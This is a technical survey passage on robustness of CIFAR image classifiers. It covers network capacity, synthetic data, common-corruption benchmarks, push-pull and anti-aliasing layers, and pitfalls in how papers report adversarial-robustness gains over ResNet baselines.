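Hu, Zou and colleagues suspect that the networks are too small. They cite Bubeck and Sellke's law and an argument that a tight certificate needs extra capacity because the scores have to change smoothly both at the boundary and around it. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) partly supports this. Adding fully connected layers to LiResNet raised certified accuracy, but the gains were diminishing by 16 layers, and the final design uses 8.

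Lai and colleagues use a theorem to argue that capacity is limited. If a family of networks has low complexity, meaning that it can't fit random labels well, its margin loss on the training images can't fall far below its error on new ones. They bound this complexity by $L$ times the average length of an image, divided by the required margin. For CIFAR, the bound is too loose to show any limit. An image whose values are all 0.5 has length 28, so with $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.2 the bound is 140, but the complexity can't exceed 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. The theorem still motivated a loss function that stops enlarging margins once they are large. On ImageNet, this loss raised LiResNet's clean accuracy by 0.5 points and its certified accuracy by 1.3.

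Prach and Lampert tested capacity more directly by training 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation. A fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Capacity therefore did not limit its performance with 50,000 images, though they expect larger networks to help with far more data. With total computation held fixed, each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of certified test accuracy. Extra computation alone helped much less.

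They also looked for features that help an ordinary classifier but are too faint for a robust one to use. They split the images into 3,072 independent patterns, ordered by how much each varies across the dataset. Removing the 512 strongest patterns left only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. The 16 strongest patterns contain about 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network using only those reached 43%. With only the strongest and weakest patterns kept, ordinary accuracy was 86% and robust accuracy was 35%. This is good evidence that CIFAR-10 contains faint, useful features like those in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues. It also helps explain why robust learning needs more data, since a robust network has to learn from patterns that generalise less easily.

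In experiments with synthetic images, too, data mattered more than the type of layer. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of constrained convolution into similar networks and trained them on the same enlarged CIFAR-10 set. Clean accuracy ranged only from 85.4% to 87.2%, and certified accuracy from 76.4% to 78.3%. Adding synthetic images made a difference several times larger for BRONet, raising clean accuracy by 5.6 points and certified accuracy by 7.7. Still, the 4 million extra images doubled the training set more than six times, so certified accuracy rose only about 1.2 points per doubling. Either synthetic images are less useful than real ones, or BRONet was too small or trained too briefly to benefit fully from them.

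LipNeXt's results suggest that capacity begins to matter once there are enough images. The table shows the effect of enlarging it on CIFAR-10.

| Weights (millions) | Training images | Clean (%) | Certified, 36/255 (%) | Certified, 72/255 (%) | Certified, 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | CIFAR only | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 | CIFAR only | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 | with synthetic | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
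| 512 | with synthetic | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without synthetic images, the larger network gains clean accuracy but loses certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that enlarging it further raised clean accuracy and lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to robust overfitting. With synthetic images, doubling the number of weights improves every accuracy figure, but clean accuracy rises by 4.5 points while certified accuracy at radius 108/255 rises by only 0.9 points.

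## Tests with random noise and common corruptions

Certificates and attacks both concern the worst perturbation within a limit, while random noise and common corruptions test the average case. On CIFAR, making networks robust to noise and corruptions has reduced clean accuracy far less than making them robust to attacks, and most of the improvement has come from training rather than architecture.

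### CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard tests by applying 15 kinds of corruption to existing test images:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (coloured specks).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
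- Digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

CIFAR-10-C applies 15 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test set at five levels of severity each, which gives 75 damaged versions. A network's score is its average accuracy over all 75.

Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the 15 main corruptions only for testing, because a network trained on one kind of blur, for example, often fails on another. For tuning, they supply four more: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. Some later papers average over all 19, which makes their scores hard to compare with averages over the main 15.

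The score for ImageNet-C, the larger version of the test, divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, so that hard corruptions don't dominate the average. Because a more accurate network will usually do better on both clean and corrupted images, a second score compares how much each network's error rises when the images are corrupted. AlexNet scores 100 on both measures, and lower is better. On the second, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, despite having a little over half its clean error. ResNeXt-50 scored 88.6, and its clean accuracy was 1 point higher than ResNet-50's.

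### Architecture against training

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) contains the best comparison of architecture and training on CIFAR. The AugMix method alters training images by passing three copies of each image through random chains of one to three operations, such as rotation or shifting, and averaging the results with random weights. It then blends that average with the original image in a random proportion. None of the operations adds noise or blur, and Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as changes in brightness.

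The training loss also penalizes the network for giving different predictions on the original image and two altered versions of it. TRADES uses a similar penalty with attacked images.

They trained each of four architectures with seven methods. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C for three of the methods. AllConvNet is a plain convolutional network, and DenseNet feeds each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

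| Network | Clean, normal (%) | Clean, adversarial (%) | Clean, AugMix (%) | Corrupted, normal (%) | Corrupted, adversarial (%) | Corrupted, AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 93.9 | 81.1 | 93.5 | 69.2 | 71.9 | 85.0 |
| DenseNet | 94.2 | 82.1 | 95.1 | 69.3 | 72.4 | 87.3 |
| WRN-40-2 | 94.8 | 82.9 | 95.1 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 88.8 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 95.7 | 84.6 | 95.8 | 72.5 | 73.0 | 89.1 |

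Under normal training, the best and worst architectures differ by 3.9 points of corruption accuracy. Switching to AugMix adds 15.7 to 18.0 points, depending on the architecture. On CIFAR-100-C, the best and worst architectures differ by 6.0 points, and AugMix adds 13.7 to 19.7. Training therefore matters about three to four times as much as architecture in this experiment.

ResNeXt-29 shows no clear advantage over WRN-40-2. After normal training, it is 0.9 points more accurate on clean images but 0.6 points less accurate on corrupted ones. With AugMix, it leads by 0.3 points on corrupted images. Differences this small could easily come from the training schedule, since ResNeXt-29 trained for 200 epochs and WRN-40-2 for 100.

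The four networks are all general-purpose designs, so the comparison probably understates how much architecture can improve robustness. The difference between architectures was larger on ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better. Switching from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-50 improved the score from 76.7 to 68.2 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, while AugMix improved a ResNet-50 from 80.6 to 68.4.

Clean accuracy can also rise while corruption accuracy falls, as happened with two popular training methods. Cutout hides part of each training image, and CutMix replaces part of it with a piece of another image. Both raised the average clean accuracy of the four networks by about half a point and lowered their corruption accuracy by more than a point.

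Adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.5 to 3.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 13. Corruption reduced the networks' accuracy by an average of 9.9 points, compared with 23.6 after normal training, but their lower clean accuracy offset most of this benefit. AugMix networks lost only 7.4 points, and their clean accuracy was slightly higher than that of normally trained networks.

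Most of AugMix's benefit comes from the variety of its images. Random chains of operations alone raised WRN-40-2's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 73.1% to 83.0%. Adding the consistency penalty brought it to 85.3%. Mixing several chains gave 86.9% without the penalty and 88.8% with it.

### High and low frequencies

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image, as a sky or a shadow does, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues added one wave at a time to the whole CIFAR-10 test set and recorded the error. A normally trained wide residual network was robust to low-frequency waves, but its error rose above 80% with high-frequency ones.

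The content of real images is concentrated in a few patterns, but Prach and Lampert's ordinary network still classified most CIFAR-10 images correctly from only the weakest 2,560 of the 3,072 patterns. Random noise with the same strength in every direction puts 83% of its energy into those 2,560. A network that depends on them therefore loses much of its information while the noise is still faint to a human eye.

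Training on noisy images and adversarial training both make a network rely less on high frequencies. *PushPull-Net* (Bennabhaktula, Alegre and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yin and colleagues (2019), in their frequency analysis, found that both methods improved robustness to several kinds of noise and blur but reduced it for fog and contrast. Fog adds a smooth, low-frequency haze, and lowering the contrast subtracts a fraction of the image's own variation, which is also mostly low-frequency. A network that relies less on high frequencies has less other information to use when the low frequencies are corrupted.

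This may explain why adversarial training improved the CIFAR-10-C average so little, as losses on some corruptions would offset gains on others. Such losses are avoidable, though. In the single-wave test, AugMix made the network far more robust to medium and high frequencies without reducing its robustness to low ones.

### Push-pull layers

Some architecture changes aim at noise directly, and one of them borrows from the visual cortex. Certain neurons in V1, the first cortical area to process vision, respond to a pattern such as a bright-to-dark edge, while the opposite pattern suppresses them. Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2019), in *A Push-Pull Layer Improves Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this to replace a network's first convolution:

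$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(k * I) - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-k_{\uparrow h} * I)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $*$ is convolution and $k$ is the learned "push" filter. The "pull" filter is $k$ enlarged by a factor $h$ with its sign reversed, so the layer adds no weights. The inhibition strength $\alpha$ sets how much of the pull response to subtract.

On a long edge, the small filter and the enlarged filter detect the same direction of change. If each gives 0.6, the pull term is zero and the output is 0.6. On a random speck, they often disagree. If the small filter gives 0.3 and the enlarged one gives −0.2, the output is 0.1 when $\alpha=1$. The subtraction therefore raises the ratio of the edge response to the speck response from 2 to 6.

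Strisciuglio and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on clean images and tested it on images with added Gaussian noise. The table gives the noise as a standard deviation, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, ordinary (%) | CIFAR-10, push-pull (%) | CIFAR-100, ordinary (%) | CIFAR-100, push-pull (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.10 | 95.93 | 80.82 | 80.39 |
| 0.032 | 85.52 | 88.94 | 56.81 | 59.77 |
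| 0.071 | 48.56 | 63.15 | 18.20 | 24.10 |
| 0.100 | 29.68 | 43.61 | 8.12 | 11.33 |
| 0.173 | 14.55 | 18.32 | 2.68 | 1.77 |

The push-pull layer lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100, but it raises accuracy under noise by up to 14.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.9 on CIFAR-100. Making the ordinary network deeper also helps, but it takes much more computation. Going from 16 to 40 layers raised accuracy by 12.4 points at a noise level of 0.071. At the same noise level, WRN-28-1 with the push-pull layer reached 50.27%, just above the ordinary WRN-28-10, which has a hundred times as many weights. On clean images, the smaller network was 3.2 points behind.

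The gain depends on the size of the pull filter. With $h=1$ and $\alpha=1$, the two terms add up to $k*I$, an ordinary convolution. With this setting in WRN-16-10, Strisciuglio and colleagues got 44.05% at a noise level of 0.071, compared with 40.57% for the ordinary network. Since the two layers compute the same thing, the 3.5-point difference probably reflects variation between training runs. With $h=2$ the gain was 15 to 18 points, too large for such variation to explain.

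Bennabhaktula and colleagues, who include Strisciuglio, redesigned the layer. In PushPull-Net, the pull filter has the same size as the push filter, with weights

$$w_{\text{pull}} = -w + w_{\max} + w_{\min}$$

where $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest weights of the push filter. The layer averages the pull response over neighbouring positions before subtracting it, and training sets $\alpha$. They also retrained the earlier layer in the form that Strisciuglio, Lopez-Antequera and Petkov (2020) had published in *Enhanced robustness of convolutional networks with a push–pull inhibition layer*. The table gives errors on CIFAR-10-C as a fraction of an ordinary ResNet-50's, so lower is better. The last row is a network that blurs its feature maps.

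| First layer or change | All 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier push-pull layer | 0.973 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| PushPull-Net, 5×5 average | 0.959 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| Blurred downsampling | 0.948 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

These gains are much smaller than those in the first results. In WRN-28-10, the push-pull layer cut errors by 24% to 28% at noise levels of 0.032 and 0.071, while in ResNet-50 the same idea cut errors under Gaussian noise by 6%. The network and the training both differ, so either could explain the gap. Averaged over all the corruptions, even the new layer removes only about 4% of the errors.

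The pattern across corruptions fits the frequency explanation. Bennabhaktula and colleagues grouped the corruptions by frequency and found that the 5×5 version cut ResNet-50's errors by 7% for high-frequency corruptions, 3% for medium ones and 1% for low ones. The small gain in the low-frequency group came entirely from frost, where errors fell by 10%, while errors for fog, brightness and contrast together rose by about 2%.

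Push-pull layers also help networks trained with data augmentation. On ImageNet-C, a push-pull layer with 3×3 averaging lowered the average error of a ResNet-50 from 61.2% to 59.0% when the network was trained with AugMix, and from 52.2% to 50.0% when it was trained with PRIME.

*Multi-Scale Unrectified Push-Pull with Channel Attention for Enhanced Corruption Robustness* (Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes the two ReLUs from the original push-pull layer, adds a squeeze-and-excitation module, and uses the result in roughly the first third of a ResNet-20. Without the ReLUs, push and pull combine into one ordinary convolution, whose filter is the original small filter plus an enlarged copy of it. The enlarged copy responds to slower changes, so the combined filter should favour lower frequencies.

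Compared with the original layer, average accuracy rose from 60.4% to 66.3% under noise and from 69.9% to 75.4% under blur. The trade-off was the same as before, with accuracy falling from 82.1% to 79.5% on clean images, from 66.7% to 62.1% in fog and from 49.9% to 46.9% under contrast changes.

Part of the gain under noise has a simpler cause. Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation function, raised the original design to 65.5% under noise and 82.6% on clean images. With GELU in both networks, the new layer improved accuracy under blur by 5.2 points but lowered it under noise by 1.6. (These figures average the results for individual corruptions, because two of the averages printed in the paper don't match them.)

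A multi-scale version, which keeps the push response and adds pull responses of several sizes, had the best clean accuracy, 83.7%, and the best average over 19 corruptions, 71.0%. However, it lost nearly all the improvement under noise, where its accuracy was 60.8%. All these networks do poorly on clean images, about 10 points below WRN-28-1 with a push-pull layer (92.9%). None has an ordinary first layer for comparison, so the experiment can compare variants of the push-pull layer but can't show how much the layer itself lowers clean accuracy.

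### Blur before downsampling, and larger maps

The blurred network in the last table addresses a different weakness, called aliasing. A convolution with a stride of 2 keeps every second position and discards the rest. A row of values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 then becomes 1, 1, 1, or 0, 0, 0 if the picture moves by one pixel. The fine pattern is lost, leaving a uniform area whose brightness depends on a tiny shift. Averaging each pair of neighbours first gives 0.5 everywhere, so the shift no longer changes the result.

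*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) adds such a blur to every layer that shrinks the feature maps. In Bennabhaktula and colleagues' comparison, this was the best single architecture change on CIFAR-10-C. It reduced errors by 15% under Gaussian noise and, unlike push-pull, by 6% under contrast changes. A later variant, which blurs before the nonlinear function, was the best on ImageNet-C but increased errors under Gaussian noise by 6% on CIFAR-10-C. CIFAR images have so few pixels that a badly placed blur may remove useful detail.

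On ImageNet, anti-aliasing doesn't seem to reduce clean accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues list a ResNet-50 with blurred pooling at 77.0% on clean images, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, and its ImageNet-C score is 73.4 instead of 80.6 (lower is better). They used an already trained model for the blurred network, so some of this difference could come from training. Hendrycks and Dietterich had measured a score of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy as the ordinary one, and using that as the baseline would roughly halve the gain.

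Xu and colleagues found that shrinking the feature maps later in ResNet-18, which raised both clean and adversarial accuracy, also raised accuracy on the 19-corruption version of CIFAR-10-C. Some of that improvement may follow from the higher clean accuracy. They also checked their argument about averaging by feeding random noise to untrained convolutional networks. With averaging, the disturbance at the output was small and shrank as the maps grew, while taking the maximum of each map did little to reduce it.

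### From noise errors to adversarial distance

Accuracy under noise and accuracy under attack both depend on how far an image lies from the decision boundary. Ford and colleagues (2019) connected the two with a calculation for a flat boundary. Suppose Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ changes every value of an image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across, and that part is a single Gaussian number with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, however many values the image has. For a boundary at l2 distance $d$,

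$$\text{error under noise} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{error under noise})$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $z$. A Gaussian number falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ therefore puts the boundary 0.23 away.

The noise moves the image by about $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or 5.5, which is 24 times as far as an attacker needs to move it. So a network can be right 99 times out of 100 under heavy noise and still be fooled by a small step in the right direction. Having 3,072 dimensions and an error rate slightly above zero is enough to explain this.

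Even a large improvement in accuracy under noise moves the boundary only slightly farther away. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% moves the flat boundary from a distance of 0.23 to 0.31. To reach the usual l2 limit of 0.5, the error would have to fall below about one in 3.5 million. The l-infinity limit of 8/255 is even harder to reach. If the boundary depends equally on all 3,072 values, a distance of 0.23 corresponds to a change of about 1/255 in each value, and withstanding 8/255 would take a distance of 1.74. The error rate at that distance would be too low for any practical test with random noise to detect. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the noise-stable network they tested failed almost completely under PGD.

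The formula breaks down in several situations:

- A real boundary can curve. If it surrounded the image like a sphere, an error of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$ would put it 5.7 away instead of 0.23. A thin spike of wrong answers could come much closer than 0.23 and almost never catch a random perturbation.
- With one flat boundary, noise can't make the network wrong more than half the time on an image it normally gets right. For WRN-28-10, with 96.1% clean accuracy, the total error could not exceed about 52%. Its measured error at $\sigma=0.1$ was 70%, so one flat boundary per image is a poor description of that network under heavy noise.
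- The formula applies to single images. An average error of 1% might mean that every image fails 1% of the time, or that one image in 50 sits right on the boundary and the rest are far from it.
- Fog, blur and contrast changes don't spread evenly over all directions, so errors on them can't be converted into a distance at all.

Experiments also show that a method can make networks more robust to common corruptions or small image changes without making them more robust to attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adversarial logit pairing, a defence that later attacks broke, still reduced unstable predictions by 41% on sequences of slightly changing images from Tiny ImageNet. Batch normalisation makes normally trained CIFAR networks more vulnerable to attacks, yet it improved the ImageNet-C score of VGG-19, an older convolutional network, from 88.9 to 81.6 (lower is better).

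### The price in clean accuracy

Noise robustness has reduced clean accuracy less than adversarial robustness has in every CIFAR comparison that reports both. Across the same four networks, AugMix raised average clean accuracy by 0.3 points, while adversarial training lowered it by 11.9 points. Among architecture changes, push-pull layers lowered the clean accuracy of WRN-28-10 by less than half a point. The damped shortcuts of Zonghan Yang and colleagues lowered it more in their two ResNets, but by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10.

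Fixing the inhibition strength in advance can reduce clean accuracy further. Bennabhaktula and colleagues fixed it at values from 0.5 to 6 in a ResNet-18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. With 3×3 averaging, clean accuracy fell from 79.3% to 74.9% on average, and errors on corrupted images fell by 7%. Nearly all the variants improve on the standard network by their measure of the trade-off, but only if a relative cut in corruption errors counts 2.81 times as much as an equal cut in clean errors. With equal weights, the version with 3×3 averaging and a learned inhibition strength still improves on the standard network.

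Robustness to random noise reduces clean accuracy less than adversarial robustness does, partly because it requires a smaller distance from the decision boundary. If the boundary is flat, an image needs to be only 0.23 away from it to be classified correctly 99% of the time under noise of standard deviation 0.1. That is less than half the usual l2 attack limit. A network can keep this distance and still use many of the faint patterns that an adversarially trained network has to ignore.

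## How gains over ResNet and ResNeXt baselines are reported

Papers on a new block, module or training method usually report their main result in a table comparing the new network with a baseline, most often ResNet-18 or a wide residual network and sometimes ResNeXt-29. The first column gives clean accuracy, and the others give accuracy under attacks such as FGSM (a single gradient step), PGD with 10 to 100 steps and AutoAttack. Many of these tables leave out details needed to judge how much a gain means.

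### Four recent tables

Gonçalves and colleagues compare their A3 module with seven other methods, in two networks and under three kinds of adversarial training. They also report that A3 increases the number of weights in ResNet-18 by 2.4% and its computation by 0.4%. But they give each accuracy as a single number, with no spread over repeated runs.

Yanyun Wang and colleagues, who perturb boundary samples less, report the average and spread of three runs. The bottom row of their table is harder to interpret because each column compares the better of their two variants with the best of four earlier methods. For WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the row shows gains in both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, but neither variant achieved both. One had 87.54% clean accuracy and 51.76% under AutoAttack, slightly below the 51.88% of TRADES. The other had 52.10% under AutoAttack but only 82.80%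 clean accuracy. A fairer comparison is between the first variant and plain adversarial training, which it extends and improves on by 0.05 points in clean accuracy and 0.80 under AutoAttack.

*GRAPE* (2026) compares a fixed ResNet-18 with a network that grows during training and needs about the same computation per image. It reports only clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-20, so any gradient masking could go unnoticed.

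*Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness* (Luo, Zou and Huang, 2025) compares a stabilised neural ODE with other neural ODEs and a normally trained ResNet-18. Its main attack table covers five attacks at two perturbation limits, but does not include AutoAttack or an adversarially trained baseline.

Gonçalves et al. and Yanyun Wang et al. report results for robustly trained networks, but not the clean accuracy of the same networks after normal training, an omission that Bunzel found to be common. Their tables therefore show how the new method changes a robust network, but not how much clean accuracy the network had already lost through robust training.

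### One comparison, many gains

Even a careful paper's results can support several different main claims. Shihua Huang and colleagues compare RobustResNet-A1 with WRN-28-10 under several training methods, including MART, which treats misclassified images differently. The WRN-28-10 results in the last two rows come from other groups.

| Training | Attack | WRN-28-10 (%) | A1 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
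| TRADES | PGD-20 | 55.90 | 58.74 | 2.84 |
| TRADES | CW-40 | 53.15 | 55.72 | 2.57 |
| TRADES | AutoAttack | 51.66 | 54.42 | 2.76 |
| Plain adversarial | PGD-20 | 52.44 | 57.62 | 5.18 |
| MART | PGD-20 | 57.69 | 59.34 | 1.65 |
| Longer, with augmentation | AutoAttack | 57.50 | 59.39 | 1.89 |
| Longer, with 500,000 extra images | AutoAttack | 62.80 | 63.70 | 0.90 |

The gain ranges from 0.9 to 5.2 points. The largest is the hardest to judge, because Huang and colleagues give neither clean accuracy nor an AutoAttack result for plain adversarial training. Their tables also print a gain of 1.5 points beside A1's AutoAttack result under TRADES, but this is A1's lead over AdvRush, the second-best network of that size, not over WRN-28-10.

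An unusually low baseline can also inflate a gain. With plain adversarial training, the CW-40 accuracies of the four wide residual networks, from smallest to largest, are 50.97%, 51.36%, 52.95% and 50.52%. The largest, WRN-70-16, breaks the upward trend, so RobustResNet-A4 leads it by 7.3 points, while the three smaller RobustResNets lead their baselines by 4.7 to 5.6.

Papers also report gains in different units. The table shows the TRADES comparison in three of these units, with AutoAttack as the test of robustness.

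| | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 84.62% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 85.46% | 54.42% | 26.75% |
| Gain in percentage points | 0.84 | 2.76 | 1.49 |
| Relative rise in accuracy | 1.0% | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Share of errors removed | 5.5% | 5.7% | 2.0% |

A1 improves robustness more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 when the gain is measured as a relative rise, although the gain in percentage points is about half as large. Its small gain in clean accuracy looks as important as its gain in robustness when both are measured as the share of errors removed. Common-corruption scores that are divided by a reference network's errors depend on the baseline in a similar way. Percentage points are the safest choice as long as the table also gives both accuracies, because the reader can then calculate the relative rise and the share of errors removed.

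GRAPE defines its gain as a relative increase and warns against reading it as percentage points. The gains in the bottom row of Yanyun Wang and colleagues' table are also relative. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, "+0.46%" under AutoAttack is a rise from 47.72% to 47.94%, or 0.22 percentage points.

### How the attack changes the gap

In Huang and colleagues' tests, RobNet trails WRN-28-10 by 3.11 points under PGD-20 and by 4.18 under AutoAttack, so PGD-20 understates the difference between two networks with the same training by about a quarter. Changing the attack can also shrink a difference, as with A3, whose gain falls from 9.5 points to 3.0.

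Comparing results from different papers is even riskier when the attacks differ. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a WRN-28-10 trained with a fast one-step method has 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Comparing the PGD figure with another network's AutoAttack result would overstate the WRN-28-10's advantage by almost 9 points.

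FGSM results deserve the least weight, especially when training also used FGSM. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how such training can suddenly fail: PGD accuracy collapses to nearly zero, while FGSM accuracy jumps and can even exceed clean accuracy. Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure. In the WRN-28-10 experiments, FGSM training at a perturbation limit of 16/255 gave the highest clean accuracy of four fast methods, 74.61%, but exactly 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

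Testing an attack on a baseline known to be vulnerable can show whether the attack is too weak. The normally trained ResNet-18 in Luo and colleagues' table has 52.48% accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255, whereas such networks normally score close to zero. Doubling the limit to 16/255 lowers its accuracy by only half a point. At 8/255, one-step FGSM reduces accuracy to 39.66%, further than ten-step PGD does. Jitter, another attack in the table, reduces it to 18.30% at 8/255 and 6.90% at 16/255. PGD was clearly failing on this network, so the neural ODE's results under the same attack are weak evidence of robustness.

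Luo and colleagues average all ten results and report a lead of 6.17 points over the best earlier stabilised neural ODE. The ordinary ResNet-18 averages 40.26% on the same results. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works, so the ResNet-18's robust accuracy is at most 18.30% at the smaller limit.

### Weak and unmatched baselines

Comparing an adversarially trained new network with a normally trained baseline mostly measures the effect of adversarial training. The baseline must be trained the same way and be a good example of its architecture.

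*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports 81.45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a normally trained ResNeXt-50, compared with 90.03% for a ResNet-50 of similar size. With the strongest adversarial training in that comparison, clean accuracy is 57.48% for the ResNeXt-50 and 71.34% for the ResNet-50. Grouped convolutions are unlikely to be the problem, because the original ResNeXt-29 reached 96.35% after normal training. Both 50-layer networks used nearly the same settings as for ImageNet, which may suit CIFAR images poorly. A module that added 5 points to this ResNeXt-50 might only be compensating for a poor setup.

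Baselines with the same name also differ between papers. Plain adversarial training of ResNet-18 gives 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack in Gonçalves and colleagues' table, but 82.92% and 46.74% in Yanyun Wang and colleagues'. The 2.5-point difference in robust accuracy is nearly as large as A3's gain. For WRN-34-10 with TRADES, Gonçalves and colleagues report a baseline of 49.33% under AutoAttack, and adding A3 raises their baseline to 51.41%. This is still below the 53.08% that Huang and colleagues list for the original TRADES network.

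Longer training can outweigh a better architecture. In *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) lists a WRN-28-10 with 55.19% accuracy under AutoAttack after 400 epochs of TRADES. Huang and colleagues trained their models for 100 epochs, and their WRN-28-10 scored 3.5 points lower than Zhong's, while their RobustResNet-A1 scored 0.8 points lower.

Copying baselines from earlier papers saves computation but makes such mismatches hard to see. Yanyun Wang and colleagues copied the figures for many methods in their wider CIFAR-100 comparisons. One of these methods, MAIL, has 60.74% clean and 22.44% robust accuracy in their table for ResNet-18, but 46.50% and 16.70% in their table for the pre-activation version of that network. Two others, MMA and SOVR, each have the same figures in both tables, so at least one table probably lists them under the wrong network.

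Some results have no matched baseline. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes a network of simulated oscillators that, without adversarial training, reaches 86.81% clean accuracy and 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack for networks with random components. The paper does not rank this result against adversarially trained networks because the architecture, training and evaluation all differ. That caution is sensible because robustness without adversarial training is a warning sign of gradient masking. The result is also fragile. In one configuration, increasing the dimension of each oscillator from 2 to 4 raised clean accuracy to 92.10% but cut robust accuracy to 0.02%.

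### Size, computation and data

A larger network may do better just because it is larger. RobustResNet-A1 has fewer weights than WRN-28-10 and needs about the same computation, so size can't explain its lead. Matching only the number of weights would be a weaker control, because networks with the same number of weights can differ greatly in computation.

Even the unit of computation varies between papers. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) lists 10.49 billion operations for a network labelled WRN-24-10. This is twice Huang and colleagues' figure for the deeper WRN-28-10, so the two counts must use different units, probably because one treats each multiply-add as two operations.

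The same paper also compares networks by fixing a target accuracy under AutoAttack and estimating how much training computation each method needs to reach it. This suits methods that reduce training computation, but the estimates come from straight lines fitted to a limited number of trained networks and are less reliable outside the range those networks cover.

Training and data can improve accuracy under AutoAttack more than the architecture does. Longer training with stronger augmentation raises RobustResNet-A1's accuracy by 5.0 points, and longer training with 500,000 extra images raises it by 9.3. Replacing WRN-28-10 with RobustResNet-A1 under the basic recipe adds only 2.8 points.

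Even when networks are trained with the same extra images, the choice of baseline can make a comparison unfair. Huang and colleagues list four published WRN-28-10 networks, all trained with those 500,000 images, with robust accuracies from 59.53% to 62.80%. A1 beats the weakest by 4.2 points and the strongest by 0.9.

### Checkpoints and repeated runs

Robust accuracy can fall by 8 points late in training, so the choice of checkpoint alone can produce a gain. Choosing the checkpoint on test images instead of held-out ones has a smaller effect, adding only 0.2 points for Rice and colleagues' ResNet-18.

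Treating the two networks differently is more risky, for example by comparing the new network's best checkpoint with the baseline's last one. Robust overfitting may explain why Gonçalves and colleagues' ResNet-18 baseline has higher clean and lower robust accuracy than Yanyun Wang and colleagues'. Yanyun Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy, while Gonçalves and colleagues don't mention how they chose theirs when describing their training.

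*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) avoids the problem by reporting results for both the best and the final checkpoint of every method. The choice of checkpoint hardly matters with enough data. When Zekai Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million synthetic images, the best checkpoint came at the end of training.

Results also vary with the random seed. The robust accuracy of Huang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 under AutoAttack has a standard deviation of 0.29 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so a gain of half a point could easily be chance. Yanyun Wang and colleagues' gain of 0.22 points is an average over three runs, but its standard error is about 0.19, so it is hard to distinguish from zero.

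Repeated runs don't remove the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of test images. An accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 0.5 points when measured on 10,000 images and 1.6 points when measured on 1,000. The difference between two networks usually has a smaller standard error when both are tested on the same images, because they tend to fail on the same difficult ones.

### Comparing with the baseline's trade-off curve

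Even a fair and precise comparison can mislead if it includes only one setting of the baseline. The decisive test is whether the new network lies beyond the baseline's whole trade-off curve between clean accuracy and robustness. Tracing that curve requires results at several settings, such as those that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

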